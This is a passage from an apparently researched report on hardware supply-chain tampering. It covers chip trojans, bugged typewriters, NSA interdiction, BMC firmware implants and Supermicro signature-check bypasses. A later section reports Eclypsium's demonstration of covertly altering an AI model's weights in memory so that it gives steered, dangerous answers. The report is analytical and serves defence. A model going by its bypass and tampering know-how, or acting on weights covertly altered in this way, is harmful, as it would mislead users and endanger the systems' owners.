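This is a fairly harsh test, because the detectors had never seen designs this large, and training on larger ones might improve them. Popryho and colleagues doubt that more data would be enough. A detector has to connect a trigger with a payload that may be far away in the circuit, but the software often has to cut a large design into pieces to fit it into memory, which can separate the trigger from the payload.

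The payloads were harmless stand-ins and nobody made a chip, so the work is better evidence about detection than about attacks. It still suggests that an attacker who already has the design files might need less skill than King's team did, because software can now find good hiding places in a design that no person could read through.

### No confirmed case in a server

All these trojans came from researchers. In August 2013 Becker and colleagues told a conference that nobody had yet found a "real" one. As of 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a hostile manufacturer putting a trojan into a commercial server chip.

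Few people could detect an alteration to a chip. King and colleagues cited a cost of up to $250,000, and up to a week's work, to reverse-engineer a single chip. The newer methods are cheaper, but they need the layout file, which the buyer of a server doesn't normally have. So most buyers couldn't inspect a processor this way even if they were willing to destroy it.

The best-known claim of a real back door in a chip involves the Actel ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip with military and industrial customers. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs announced that they had found undocumented functions in it. They extracted a secret key that unlocked the functions by sending commands through the chip's test connection while precisely measuring its power use. They said that anyone with the key could bypass the chip's security and read or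 change the design a customer had loaded onto it.

Some early news reports blamed China, but the researchers hadn't shown that anyone there was involved. The security consultant Robert Graham replied that manufacturers often leave debugging features in their chips, and that this was probably one of them. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied designing any means of bypassing the customer's security. It said that the function was for factory testing, and that it disabled the function in the chips it shipped.

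The dispute was mostly about what the function was for. A forgotten debugging feature may be as useful as a deliberate back door to an intruder who has the key and can reach the test connection. But only a deliberate back door would be a hardware trojan, and a photograph of the circuit can't show why someone added the function.

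## Known cases of tampered hardware

Governments have tampered with equipment on its way to their targets, and a few cases are well documented. The most convincing evidence is a tampered device that outsiders can examine. An official admission is nearly as good, especially if it embarrasses the people making it. A leaked document can show what an agency told its own staff, though its author may have been boasting. An anonymous report is the weakest evidence, because readers can't question the source.

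| Case | Machines altered | Who received them | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet typewriter bugs, 1976–84 | 16 | US embassy in Moscow and consulate in Leningrad | Specimens and the victim's official history |
| NSA interdiction, described in 2010 | Unknown | Chosen targets, including Syria's telephone company | Leaked documents |
| Counterfeit Cisco switches, 2019 | 2 examined, total unknown | Anyone who bought one | Specimens |
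| Exploding pagers in Lebanon, 2024 | About 5,000 | Hezbollah | Specimens and an official admission |
| Chinese inverters and batteries, 2025 | Undisclosed | Buyers in general | Anonymous reports, which a later government study did not confirm |

### Sixteen typewriters

The Soviet Union bugged 16 IBM Selectric typewriters at American diplomatic posts, 13 in Moscow and three in Leningrad. The first arrived in October 1976, and nobody found a bug until July 1984. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, describes the bugging and the agency's investigation, Project GUNMAN.

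A Selectric typewriter prints with a ball covered in characters. When a typist presses a key, metal arms turn and tilt the ball to the right position. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with non-magnetic ones that had a strong magnet at the tip. Sensors inside a hollowed metal bar detected which magnets moved, which roughly identified the character. The bug reduced each character to four bits, which allow only 16 combinations, so the listeners had to work out some letters from probability. It stored eight characters at a time and then sent them by radio to a nearby listening post.

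The Soviets evidently knew how American inspectors worked. The bar looked like one solid piece of metal. The bugs transmitted in very short bursts on the same frequency band as Soviet television stations, and their operators could switch them off when an inspection team arrived.

American inspectors came close to discovering the bugs in 1978, when they found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician also examined typewriters that year, but he assumed that any bug would draw on the machine's power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and a capacitor. Maneki says he missed the bugs because they ran on batteries at the time. But by her own dates, a typewriter with a mains-powered bug had been shipped to Moscow in November 1977, so he may have missed that bug too, or never examined that machine.

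The tip-off came from an ally that had found a different Soviet bug in its own equipment. Crypto Museum says the ally was France and the bug was in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy. In February 1984 President Reagan approved an NSA plan to replace the American embassy's electronic equipment and examine the old machines in the United States. The agency sent in about 10 tons of equipment and took out 11, telling most of the embassy staff that it was an upgrade. It could get only 50 of the 250 typewriters it needed, so it replaced the ones used in the most sensitive offices.

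About 25 people searched the returned equipment, comparing X-rays of each item with X-rays of a normal one. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. His colleagues argued the next morning about whether he had found a bug, because some Selectrics had memory circuits that could explain the extra parts. The number of circuits inside the metal bar persuaded them that he had. The technician, who received a $5,000 bonus, attributed the discovery to luck. Six of the 44 typewriters sent home had bugs, and inspectors found the other ten at the two posts.

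The figure of eight years applies only to the oldest bugs. At least nine of the 16 typewriters arrived in 1982 or later, and four of those had been in Moscow for only about six months. The Soviets used five versions of the design and kept adding machines, which suggests that they valued the information. Nobody could establish what the Soviets had learned, because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years and the FBI couldn't find out who had used which typewriter.

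NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit a bug in half an hour. Maneki infers that Soviet intelligence most likely did this while Soviet customs held the typewriters, which would make it a case of interdiction. The bugs themselves are not in doubt, because the NSA took them apart and its museum has put one of the metal bars on display.

### The NSA's intercepted parcels

Twenty-six years after finding the typewriter bugs, the NSA described in an internal newsletter how it tampered with other countries' equipment. The article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), was among the documents that Edward Snowden later leaked. According to the article, the agency intercepts shipments of servers and routers and diverts them to a secret location, where staff install "beacon implants", repack the equipment and send it on to the buyer. One photograph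 shows staff carefully opening a box, and another shows the workstation where they install the implants.

An NSA manager gave one example in the article. The agency had altered equipment bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which planned to use it in the country's internet backbone. After several months, a beacon contacted the NSA. Analysts explored the network and found that Syria's mobile telephone system used the same backbone. The NSA could then collect records of who had called whom and where they were, and gained a way into mobile networks elsewhere in the region.

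This is good evidence that the NSA intercepted equipment and altered it. It is weaker evidence for added chips, because the author didn't explain whether a beacon was an extra part or malicious code that somebody loaded after opening the box. The article also doesn't give the number of altered machines, for Syria or in total.

A separate leak describes actual parts. In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published what Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* calls a catalogue of the agency's spying products. They included many kinds of added hardware, such as custom-made cables and modified USB plugs. These four examples went inside the target's own equipment:

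| Name in the catalogue | Where the part goes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| GODSURGE | The debugging connection of a Dell server | Direct access to the main processor |
| FIREWALK | Inside an Ethernet socket | A small hidden computer on the network connection |
| IRONCHEF | A management connection inside an HP server | Radio contact with the machine, and a way back in |
| GINSU | An expansion slot in a desktop PC | Restoring malicious software after a reinstall |

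GODSURGE used JTAG, a connection that engineers use to test and control a processor. iTnews' *Dell, others named in NSA spying program* reported that GODSURGE was for Dell's PowerEdge servers. Hudson's *Modchips of the State* pointed out that GODSURGE's existence contradicts Supermicro's claim that an outsider would need a complete plan of the board. FIREWALK makes Appleboum's account of a chip in a Supermicro network socket less far-fetched, although it isn't evidence that he found one.

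IRONCHEF and GINSU are the most relevant to persistence. If a reinstall removes the NSA's software, GINSU's added part can restore it the next time the computer starts, according to the catalogue text in Schneier on Security's *GINSU* (2014). With IRONCHEF, if the software disappears, the agency can use the hardware to get back into the server and find out why, according to the entry reproduced in Schneier on Security's *IRONCHEF*. In both cases software does most of the spying, and the added part is a backup in case that software is removed. According to both entries, the NSA installs the parts through interdiction.

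A catalogue can't show how many customers a product had. The security company LevelBlue noted in a blog post that nobody had produced a physical example of these implants, and advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of the descriptions. That seems a little too cautious, since the newsletter independently describes the interceptions, but the evidence for GODSURGE and FIREWALK is still only a document.

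Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama about the interceptions after the photographs came out, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015). As the title indicates, the company also began sending some equipment to false addresses. Interdiction depends on knowing which parcel to open, and false addresses make that harder.

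### Counterfeit switches with an extra circuit

In autumn 2019, some network switches at an IT company stopped working after a software upgrade. The company discovered that they were counterfeits of Cisco's Catalyst 2960-X, and the security firm F-Secure took two of them apart. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich 2020), written by the lead investigator, reports that the counterfeiters had bypassed the switches' Secure Boot check using a previously undocumented flaw.

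The two switches used different hardware to get past Cisco's checks. According to TechCentral.ie, one had an add-on circuit that exploited the flaw. The copying was good enough that the counterfeiters must have either invested heavily in reproducing Cisco's design or had access to its confidential engineering documents.

F-Secure looked for a back door in the counterfeit Cisco switches and concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that there was none. Janushkevich acknowledged that the absence of a back door is hard to verify. He thought the counterfeiters probably just wanted to make money, but said in Help Net Security's *Investigation highlights the dangers of using counterfeit Cisco switches* that attackers use the same kind of approach to get into companies secretly.

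These switches involved fraud rather than spying, but an outside firm examined them and described them publicly. They show that equipment with an added circuit for defeating a start-up check can reach an ordinary buyer through ordinary sellers and work well enough that nobody looks inside. The circuit's makers also had far less money than a government. But a routine upgrade exposed the fraud, and Hudson and Markettos thought the same kind of event might disable an implant on a BMC's flash line.

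### Pagers sold to a single buyer

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon at almost the same moment. Most belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed group, which had been using pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. The explosions killed at least 12 people, including two children, and injured more than 2,700. Some of Hezbollah's handheld radios exploded the next day.

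Hezbollah had bought about 5,000 of the pagers, each with a small amount of explosive hidden in the battery pack. Lebanese officials examined some of the devices and told the United Nations that they were already rigged when they entered the country. In November 2024 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged approving the attack.

The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. Former Israeli intelligence officers later described on American television how Israel had used shell companies to produce and sell them. Israel had become the supplier and knew who the buyer was before making the pagers, so it didn't have to intercept shipments or bribe a factory.

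The pager bombs are the clearest evidence that somebody can tamper with hardware by the thousand. They are also the best precedent for Rayne's suggestion that spies could alter a batch of servers made for one customer. But a pager bomb is much simpler than a server implant. It has to recognise one message and work once, and it doesn't matter if it is discovered immediately afterwards, while an implant for spying has to work for years without anyone noticing it.

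### Radios in solar inverters

Inverters convert the electricity from solar panels and batteries into the form that homes and power grids use, and China makes most of them. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that American experts had taken apart some Chinese inverters and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. One source said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. The sources wouldn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found.

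An inverter normally has a remote connection for updates and maintenance, which electricity companies typically protect with a firewall. A separate radio could bypass the firewall, which might let somebody switch off many inverters at once and destabilise the grid. A US Department of Energy spokesman said that undocumented functions "may not have malicious intent" but that buyers needed to know about them.

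Later reports seemed to corroborate the story. An industry group in Denmark said it had found unexplained components in imported energy equipment. In August 2025 the US highway agency warned that inverters and batteries beside American roads might contain hidden radios, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The transport department said the warning summarised "public and unclassified reporting", so it may partly repeat the Reuters story, in which case it doesn't count as a second source.

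The first detailed findings came in January 2026. The Department of Energy's laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters and found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Two of the inverters communicated in ways that differed from their documentation, but the department judged the differences unintentional and harmless, explaining that manufacturers often document only the functions that are switched on. In Moscow in 1984, NSA technicians also frequently found that embassy equipment didn't match the original diagrams. An undocumented part is a reason to look more closely, but such parts are too common to establish tampering by themselves.

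Testing thirty inverters would probably reveal hidden radios if they were widespread, but could easily miss them if they were rare. Assuming the laboratories picked inverters at random and recognised every hidden radio, they would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one radio if 10% of inverters had them. If only 1% did, they would have found none about three times out of four. The published accounts of the study discuss only inverters, so the claim about batteries remains open. The department shared its report with some energy companies but hasn't released it publicly, as Reuters noted in February 2026.

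In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) nevertheless added inverters made in any foreign country to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. According to *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026), the ban covers new models, but shops can keep selling those the FCC has already approved. The reasons quoted in the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) are that the United States depends on foreign suppliers and that an inverter's remote connection could let outsiders switch it off or collect data. Both reasons would apply even if the inverters had no hidden parts, so the ban doesn't support the 2025 story.

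### How custody fails

Interdiction works because buyers rarely know who has handled their equipment. A recent criminal case, still untried, involves no implant, but it shows how easily someone might deceive even people who check. Gerut (2026) covers the case, which concerns the $2.5 billion smuggling scheme mentioned earlier, in *Supermicro CEO insists ‘no one’ beyond indicted employees were involved*. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, filled a warehouse with thousands of fake servers to convince inspectors that the real ones had not gone to China. They also allege that he and two other defendants used hair dryers to remove the shipping labels from packages. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027.

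If the allegations are true, inspectors checking the servers' location mistook dummies for the real machines. An ordinary buyer, who has less reason to be suspicious, might check only that the labels match the order, which wouldn't reveal whether someone had opened a box or swapped a board in transit.

The NSA took far more trouble with the equipment it sent to Moscow in 1984. Before shipping, its staff X-rayed and dismantled every item to record what it normally looked like. They coated components with a material that would show interference, and sealed the machines in plastic bags that they thought the Soviets couldn't copy. They also put microscopic marks on the staples in the burlap around the crates, and light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened the doors. As far as the agency knows, nobody tampered with any of it. A company buying thousands of servers could adopt some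 of these precautions, such as X-raying a sample, but dismantling every machine would be very expensive.

### Targeted and mass tampering

Hudson argued in *Modchips of the State* that a covert operation should be *concealed*, so that the target doesn't notice the implant, and *contained*, so that the implant reaches only the target. It should also have a *cover* story, so that anyone who finds the implant can't easily tell who put it there.

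Interdiction can pass all three tests. The interceptors work on a finished machine and can reseal the box afterwards. They choose a parcel by its address, so nobody else receives an altered machine. If the buyer eventually finds the implant, suspicion could fall on the manufacturer, a shipping company, a customs office or a repair technician. But the Americans had little doubt about who had bugged typewriters in Moscow, because the Soviet authorities had controlled the delivery.

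Hudson thought that factory insertion passes only the first test, and only with a lot of work. He visited a circuit-board factory in Guangzhou, not one of Supermicro's, to see what attackers would have to change. To add holes or wires, they would have to alter the files that control drilling and etching. They would also have to get past a machine that scans each bare board and compares it with the intended design. To hide a part between the board's layers, they might also have to modify the equipment that tests the electrical connections.

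Keeping altered boards away from unintended recipients is the bigger problem, because the factory usually doesn't know who will receive its boards. Any one of those recipients could expose the tampering by examining a board and publishing a photograph. Hudson acknowledged that boards made specially for one customer are an exception.

Nobody has an innocent reason to bury a chip between the layers of a circuit board, but Hudson's judgement about cover seems too strict for a part on the surface, because factories have a problem with ordinary fraud. One company told him it was certain that workers would load the assembly machines with cheap substitutes unless it had someone on site. A spy's component could pass for one of these. When F-Secure found an added circuit in a counterfeit switch, it reasonably concluded that the motive was money, and a government that had planted an implant might welcome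 the same conclusion.

The two confirmed cases of spying through altered hardware in this section, the typewriters and the NSA's interceptions, were aimed at chosen targets. The pager operation involved many devices but only one buyer. The counterfeit switches could have gone to anyone, and their sellers wanted as many customers as possible. None of these cases matches the most ambitious version of the Supermicro allegation, in which a government adds a spying device on a production line and lets the boards go to whoever buys them.

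Interdiction would be difficult to scale to a whole data centre. If altering a server took half an hour, as the NSA estimated for a typewriter, 10,000 servers would take 5,000 hours of skilled work. A team of 20 could finish in a little over six weeks, but the buyer would probably ask why the delivery was late, and many more people would have to keep the secret. A government that wanted to reach every machine would do better to control the supplier of a single large order, as in the pager operation.

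## Whether firmware makes an added chip unnecessary

Sceptics of the Supermicro story often argue that spies who can rewrite a server's firmware don't need to plant a chip in it. In November 2018, Schneier gave this as one of his two reasons for not believing the story. Markettos gave the usual reply, that a buyer's first firmware update would erase malicious firmware installed at the factory but wouldn't remove an added chip.

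That reply applies only to firmware that somebody altered before delivery, because a remote intruder can wait until the buyer has finished updating. The reply also assumes that an update removes the old firmware, which isn't always true.

The sceptics' argument is also incomplete, because it assumes that spies stop at the easiest method. The NSA had many malicious programs, yet its leaked catalogue also listed added hardware that could restore such programs if somebody removed them. So it matters how long a firmware implant can last without added hardware.

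### An implant that faked its own removal

In December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, announced that it had found a firmware implant in iLO 4, the BMC in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers. It named the implant iLOBleed and had first noticed it in 2020. Attackers had used it to wipe the servers of Iranian organisations, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. Amnpardaz gave no other details about the victims. Nobody has established who was responsible, though SecurityWeek thought the implant's sophistication pointed to a well-resourced group of the kind that governments run.

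iLOBleed blocked firmware updates and faked their success, but the forgery had one obvious mistake. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a picture in which an infected BMC claims to be running version 2.55, but its login page still has the design of version 2.30. Hulshof, in *DIVD-2021-00039*, a case file from a Dutch institute that tracks vulnerabilities, also noted that the attackers had failed to copy the latest page. If they had been more careful, an administrator looking at the screen would have had no reason to doubt the update.

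Moore, whose survey of BMCs is discussed below, says the implant wiped disks on command. This is a strange use for a hidden implant, since the victim is bound to notice. But if the implant stays in the BMC while the victim restores the server from a backup, the attackers can wipe the disks again.

HPE (2022) responded with a security advisory saying that it had fixed the underlying flaw in 2017 and that iLO 4's successor, iLO 5, was not affected. So at least some of the victims were probably running firmware that was about three years out of date, which is some evidence against the claim that buyers keep their firmware current. But Iranian organisations may have had unusual trouble getting updates because of American sanctions, and a company like Apple or Amazon is presumably more diligent.

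iLOBleed is the best evidence for the sceptics' argument, because real attackers used it and it survived the remedy that was supposed to make an added part worthwhile. It did so without any change to the hardware.

A business can also inherit a firmware implant without buying any hardware, because some cloud companies rent out whole servers that pass from one customer to the next. In 2019 researchers at the firmware security company Eclypsium described an attack they called Cloudborne, in which one customer leaves malicious code in the BMC's firmware and the code is still there when the next customer arrives. This was research and not a known crime.

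### Supermicro's update check

A manufacturer can make firmware implants harder to install by signing its updates. Before a Supermicro BMC installs new firmware, it computes a fingerprint of the parts the signature is supposed to cover. It then uses Supermicro's public key to check the fingerprint against the signature. If anyone has changed those parts, the check should fail.

On several products, however, the uploaded firmware image contained the list of parts to check. An attacker who altered an image could also alter its list, so that the BMC checked only genuine data and then installed the malicious code along with it.

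NVIDIA's security team found this flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. The fixed firmware accepted only certain entries in the list, at certain positions in the image, but it still took the list from the image. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), a report for the firmware security company Binarly, described how Binarly had made a list that satisfied all the new rules and still got altered firmware installed. Supermicro confirmed the problem, CVE-2025-7937.

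Binarly found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in a newer motherboard, the X13SEM-F. This one was more embarrassing for Supermicro, which advertised the board as having a root of trust, a feature that is supposed to stop the BMC from starting altered firmware. Binarly changed the kernel, the core of the BMC's operating system, and the BMC still ran it because the start-up check covered only the small program that loads the kernel.

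Supermicro fixed that flaw as well, but Binarly found the fix incomplete. The new rules restricted where the list could be, but didn't properly check the list's description of itself. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, Binarly reported the problem in October 2025, and both firms made it public in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12007. Binarly also noticed that the BMC accepted older versions of its firmware, so an intruder with enough access might be able to undo a later fix.

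To exploit these flaws, an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC or has to trick an administrator into installing the altered image. The flaws are useful to an intruder who already has control and wants to keep it. Ivanov explained that they could give the attacker complete and lasting control of both the BMC and the server's main operating system, which is roughly what Bloomberg's chip was supposed to provide.

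No one has publicly reported an attack that used the flaws. Supermicro also said it knew of no malicious use of a separate BMC flaw, CVE-2025-12006, which the security team at the cloud company CoreWeave had found. This is a little reassuring, but few companies inspect their BMC firmware, and they would have no particular reason to inspect an image that had passed the official check.

The flaws are recent, but the attack Bloomberg described supposedly ended in 2015. Attacking firmware was probably easier then. Wood noted that Supermicro's BMC chips still had no signature check at start-up in 2018. If Chinese intelligence had administrator access to a Supermicro BMC in 2015, an extra chip would seem to have added little except a way to survive careful cleaning.

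Better update checks would not have stopped an added part, though. A part on the line between the flash chip and the BMC acts after the update, so only a check at start-up can catch it. On the X13SEM-F, an added part that altered the kernel but not the loading program would presumably have passed that check, as Binarly's altered kernel did.

### How many controllers an intruder could reach

Moore, who founded the network security company runZero, presented the largest recent survey of BMCs in August 2026. His team scanned the public internet and also examined a sample of devices inside company networks. These are the main counts:

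| | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-management devices of all kinds | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Open to anyone through flaws known before the study | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open to anyone once the new flaws are included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Give out a scrambled password that an attacker can try to crack | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

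The internet percentages are probably too low. Moore's total includes about 28,000 decoys, which security researchers set up to attract attackers, and his team didn't test those. Without them, the share of internet devices open to anyone would be about 29%, almost the same as the share inside companies.

The numbers vary somewhat between accounts. Another of Moore's slides gives 83,659 BMCs on the internet, while TechSpot reported more than 86,000, of which 54% had a critical flaw. TechSpot was working partly from an email Moore sent before his talk, so it may have had earlier figures. Moore's slides list fewer critical-risk hosts, 28,532, but that is still about 35% of the BMCs.

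Moore's team confirmed 123 flaws in products from 31 makers. Exploiting most of them requires a valid login, but the team also found four ways to gain administrator control without one, on products from three makers. It ran its own code on both real and emulated servers. The team used AI models to help analyse 282 versions of firmware from 40 makers and did most of the work in about a month, so searching many makers' firmware for flaws no longer requires a government's resources.

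One of the new flaws is that some BMCs let an administrator restore saved settings from an unsigned file. An attacker can use this to plant a program that runs whenever the BMC starts, and resetting the BMC doesn't remove it. The attack worked on about four generations of the product. Moore's team needed only a login, whereas Hudson had needed a device on the board to slip a similar program into the BMC's settings.

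The survey counted machines that an attacker could enter, not machines with implants. Moore acknowledged that it is hard to get from control of a BMC to its firmware, so an intruder could stay permanently on fewer servers than the table lists, and nobody knows how many fewer. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* says that the flaws "may enable lateral movement or persistence", which is an inference rather than a finding. The same page explains how customers can use runZero's product to find affected devices, but Moore also released a free scanner, so outsiders can check his results.

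Attackers use BMC flaws. Moore mentions ransomware that spread through BMCs in 2018. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the first BMC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The flaw was in firmware from AMI, which several server makers use.

### Altering an AI model while it runs

An intruder below the operating system can steal files and may also be able to change an AI model's answers. In October 2026 Eclypsium published a report on how this could be done by tampering with the machine that runs the model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A careful operator checks that the weights file is genuine before loading it. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's central point, that a sufficiently privileged component can change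 the weights in memory after that check.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a news story from Taiwan, described two demonstrations. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of getting immediate medical help. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it. Two outside experts in hardware security endorsed the findings.

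The demonstrations support the claim that someone with enough control of the machine can quietly steer a model. Eclypsium argues more broadly that many components could provide that control. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that Eclypsium's list includes firmware, memory controllers and management processors, a category that covers BMCs. But the easiest target, according to the report, is the host machine with its operating system and drivers, where an intruder needs neither a firmware implant nor an added chip. Eclypsium also raised the possibility that a subtle change could make a model write insecure code, which would be much more valuable to a spy than a wrong answer about Taiwan.

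*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's account of the demonstration, says that NVIDIA was Eclypsium's partner in it. An NVIDIA spokesperson nevertheless told reporters that strong protections on memory access block this kind of attack. Both statements could be true if the attack works only on machines where those protections are off, or where the intruder has enough privilege to get around them. Eclypsium has a reason to stress the danger because it sells products that protect AI infrastructure, while NVIDIA has a reason to play it down.

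Independent work supports the narrower point that a model is vulnerable in memory. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in a graphics processor's memory. This is sabotage rather than control, because anyone using the model would soon notice it was broken.

A change to a model's weights in memory lasts only until the model is loaded again from a clean copy. To keep a model altered for months, an intruder would need code that repeats the change after every restart, and the firmware is a natural place to put it. The Eclypsium report is therefore better evidence of what an intruder could do with persistence than of how to get it.

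### Firmware and hardware implants compared

| | Firmware implant | Hardware implant |
|---|---|---|
| Remote installation | Possible, given administrator access or a suitable flaw | Impossible; someone has to handle the board or work where it is made |
| Number of machines reachable | Potentially every machine that shares the flaw or password | A few by interdiction, or a whole production run by factory insertion |
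| Survival of a firmware update | Sometimes, as with iLOBleed | Usually, unless the new firmware moves the data it relies on |
| Survival of a direct rewrite of the flash chip | No, unless another infected component puts it back | Yes |
| Evidence left behind | Altered code, which the intruder may be able to delete remotely | A physical part, which the intruder can't easily get back |

The sceptics are clearly right that firmware implants are easier to install and can reach more machines. An attacker with a flaw in a common BMC can try thousands of machines in an afternoon and loses very little if an attempt fails. Updates make less difference than Markettos supposed, since a good firmware implant can survive them and an added part may not. The hardware implant's one clear technical advantage over firmware is therefore the direct rewrite.

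This advantage matters only against an owner who connects a programming device to the flash chips. Hardly any company would do this to every server it buys. A few might, after discovering an intrusion or because they handle secrets, and those are also the companies a government would most like to spy on. A hardware implant therefore makes much more sense against a few very careful targets than on boards for 30 assorted companies, including a bank.

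An added part can also get into a network that no outsider can reach. If the owner keeps the BMCs on an isolated network and uses good passwords, a remote attacker may never get the administrator access needed to exploit the flaws Binarly found. An added part or firmware altered at the factory would already be inside that network, but the buyer might replace the firmware before it had done anything.

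Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, suggested in 2018 that an attacker could combine the two methods. The factory would alter only three or four boards in a large order. Those boards would stay inactive during the buyer's acceptance tests and then infect their neighbours with ordinary malware. An investigator who found the malware would probably take it for a normal break-in and never look for a chip.

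Because the software does the spreading, this approach is a clever answer to FitzPatrick's objection that hardware attacks don't scale. It also leaves fewer altered boards to find. But nobody has demonstrated it, and it depends heavily on a few boards, any of which might be stored as spares. The isolated network is also a problem, since the malware still needs a way to send data out.

An inspector can find a firmware implant by comparing the flash chip's contents with a clean image, but that check would miss an added part like Hudson's. If the owner does find such a part, though, it is very hard to explain away, because it means that someone had physical access to the board, whereas malicious code could have come from anyone on the internet. A government that cares about deniability therefore has good reason to prefer firmware.

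### What "unremovable" means

Original claims about firmware implants are usually narrower than later accounts by the press and security companies, which often call the implants permanent or impossible to remove. Amnpardaz wrote that iLOBleed "cannot be removed by firmware upgrades", according to Security Affairs' *New iLOBleed Rootkit, the first time ever that malware targets iLO firmware*. That is accurate, but it would be false to say that iLOBleed cannot be removed at all, because an owner could still rewrite the flash chip with a separate device, as ESET recommended for the LoJax implant in 2018.

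Eclypsium wrote that attacks like Cloudborne survive a reinstalled operating system and "standard security measures". Such measures rarely include taking a server apart. Supermicro warned that the flaw CoreWeave found could lead to "permanent compromise of the controller" and told customers to install a BMC update. The update fixes the flaw on a clean machine, but it may do nothing if an intruder has already used the flaw to take over the BMC, because the BMC installs its own updates.

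An infected BMC can reject updates that would remove the infection. According to Ivanov, a Supermicro BMC checks a new image with a public key from the firmware it is running. TechSpot reported that on some makers' BMCs an administrator could replace the keys that verify firmware. An intruder who replaced them could make the BMC reject the manufacturer's updates and accept only the intruder's own. To an administrator, this would look much like unremovable malware. But if the key is stored in the flash chip with the rest of the firmware, rewriting the chip directly restores the manufacturer's key.

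"Unremovable" generally means that the owner can't remove the implant over the network with administrators' usual tools, without opening the case. A technician can still remove it by rewriting the flash chips, but doing this for many servers takes a lot of labor. Suppose that rewriting a chip takes ten minutes and each server has two that need it. One server would take 20 minutes, but ten thousand would take about 3,300 hours, or a little over four weeks for a team of 20. The team would also need a clean image for each model of board, and would have to keep every cleaned machine away from the infected ones until the work was finished. Some owners would decide that it was easier to buy new servers.

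## What the missing specimen shows

Eight years after Bloomberg's first report, nobody has let outsiders examine a Supermicro board with an added chip. In November 2018, eight weeks after the report, Schneier argued that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards "en masse", "we would have seen a photo of the alleged chip already". He later changed his mind for reasons other than a photograph turning up, so the argument is still worth testing. It works only if people examined enough boards, would have recognised an implant, and would have told the public.

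### What factory checks would miss

Factories inspect boards mainly to catch manufacturing faults. In *The Big Hack Explained*, Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020) review the usual inspection methods and which of them a deliberate change could evade. They treat Bloomberg's report as fact, but their comparison of the methods doesn't depend on it.

| Check | How it works | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
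| Bare-board test | Before assembly, probes confirm that the copper connections match the design | Any part that someone adds during assembly or later |
| Optical inspection | A camera and software compare the board's surface with the design | A part between the layers, or a chip that looks like the part it replaced |
| In-circuit test | Probes measure values such as resistance on the assembled board | A part that doesn't affect the measured points |
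| Functional test | Equipment feeds the board inputs and checks the outputs | An implant that stays inactive during the test |
| X-ray | An image shows the inside of the board and its parts | A fake chip that resembles the real one inside, or altered code |

An X-ray is the best of these checks against an implant like Hudson's, because a chip and a resistor look different inside. But Mehta and colleagues estimate that one X-ray image takes hours, compared with seconds for an ordinary camera. In the letter quoted by The Register, Supermicro told its customers that it inspects every board visually and functionally but uses X-rays only for spot checks. A chip disguised as a resistor could therefore leave the factory without being X-rayed, provided it passed the electrical tests.

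Most of these checks also need a trustworthy reference. If the attackers had built the chip into the board's design, as Quinn said, and had also changed the files that the inspection machines use, the altered boards would have matched those files. *Modchips of the State* quotes Supermicro's answer that one contractor's changes wouldn't match the other parts of the design. That is a good safeguard if somebody compares the parts away from the factory. But an outside buyer needs an untampered board for comparison, which Harrison and colleagues note is often hard to get.

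### A teardown by outsiders

After Bloomberg's story, Sophia D'Antoine and a team at River Loop Security took Supermicro hardware apart to look for implants (River Loop Security, 2018). They had no circuit plans from Supermicro, so they used detailed scans and electrical probes to work out what each part did and what it was connected to. They were looking for a part that joined systems with no reason to be joined. They X-rayed some areas to check for buried components. They also copied the contents of the memory chips and compared them with official firmware, though such copies often differ for innocent reasons, such as stored settings.

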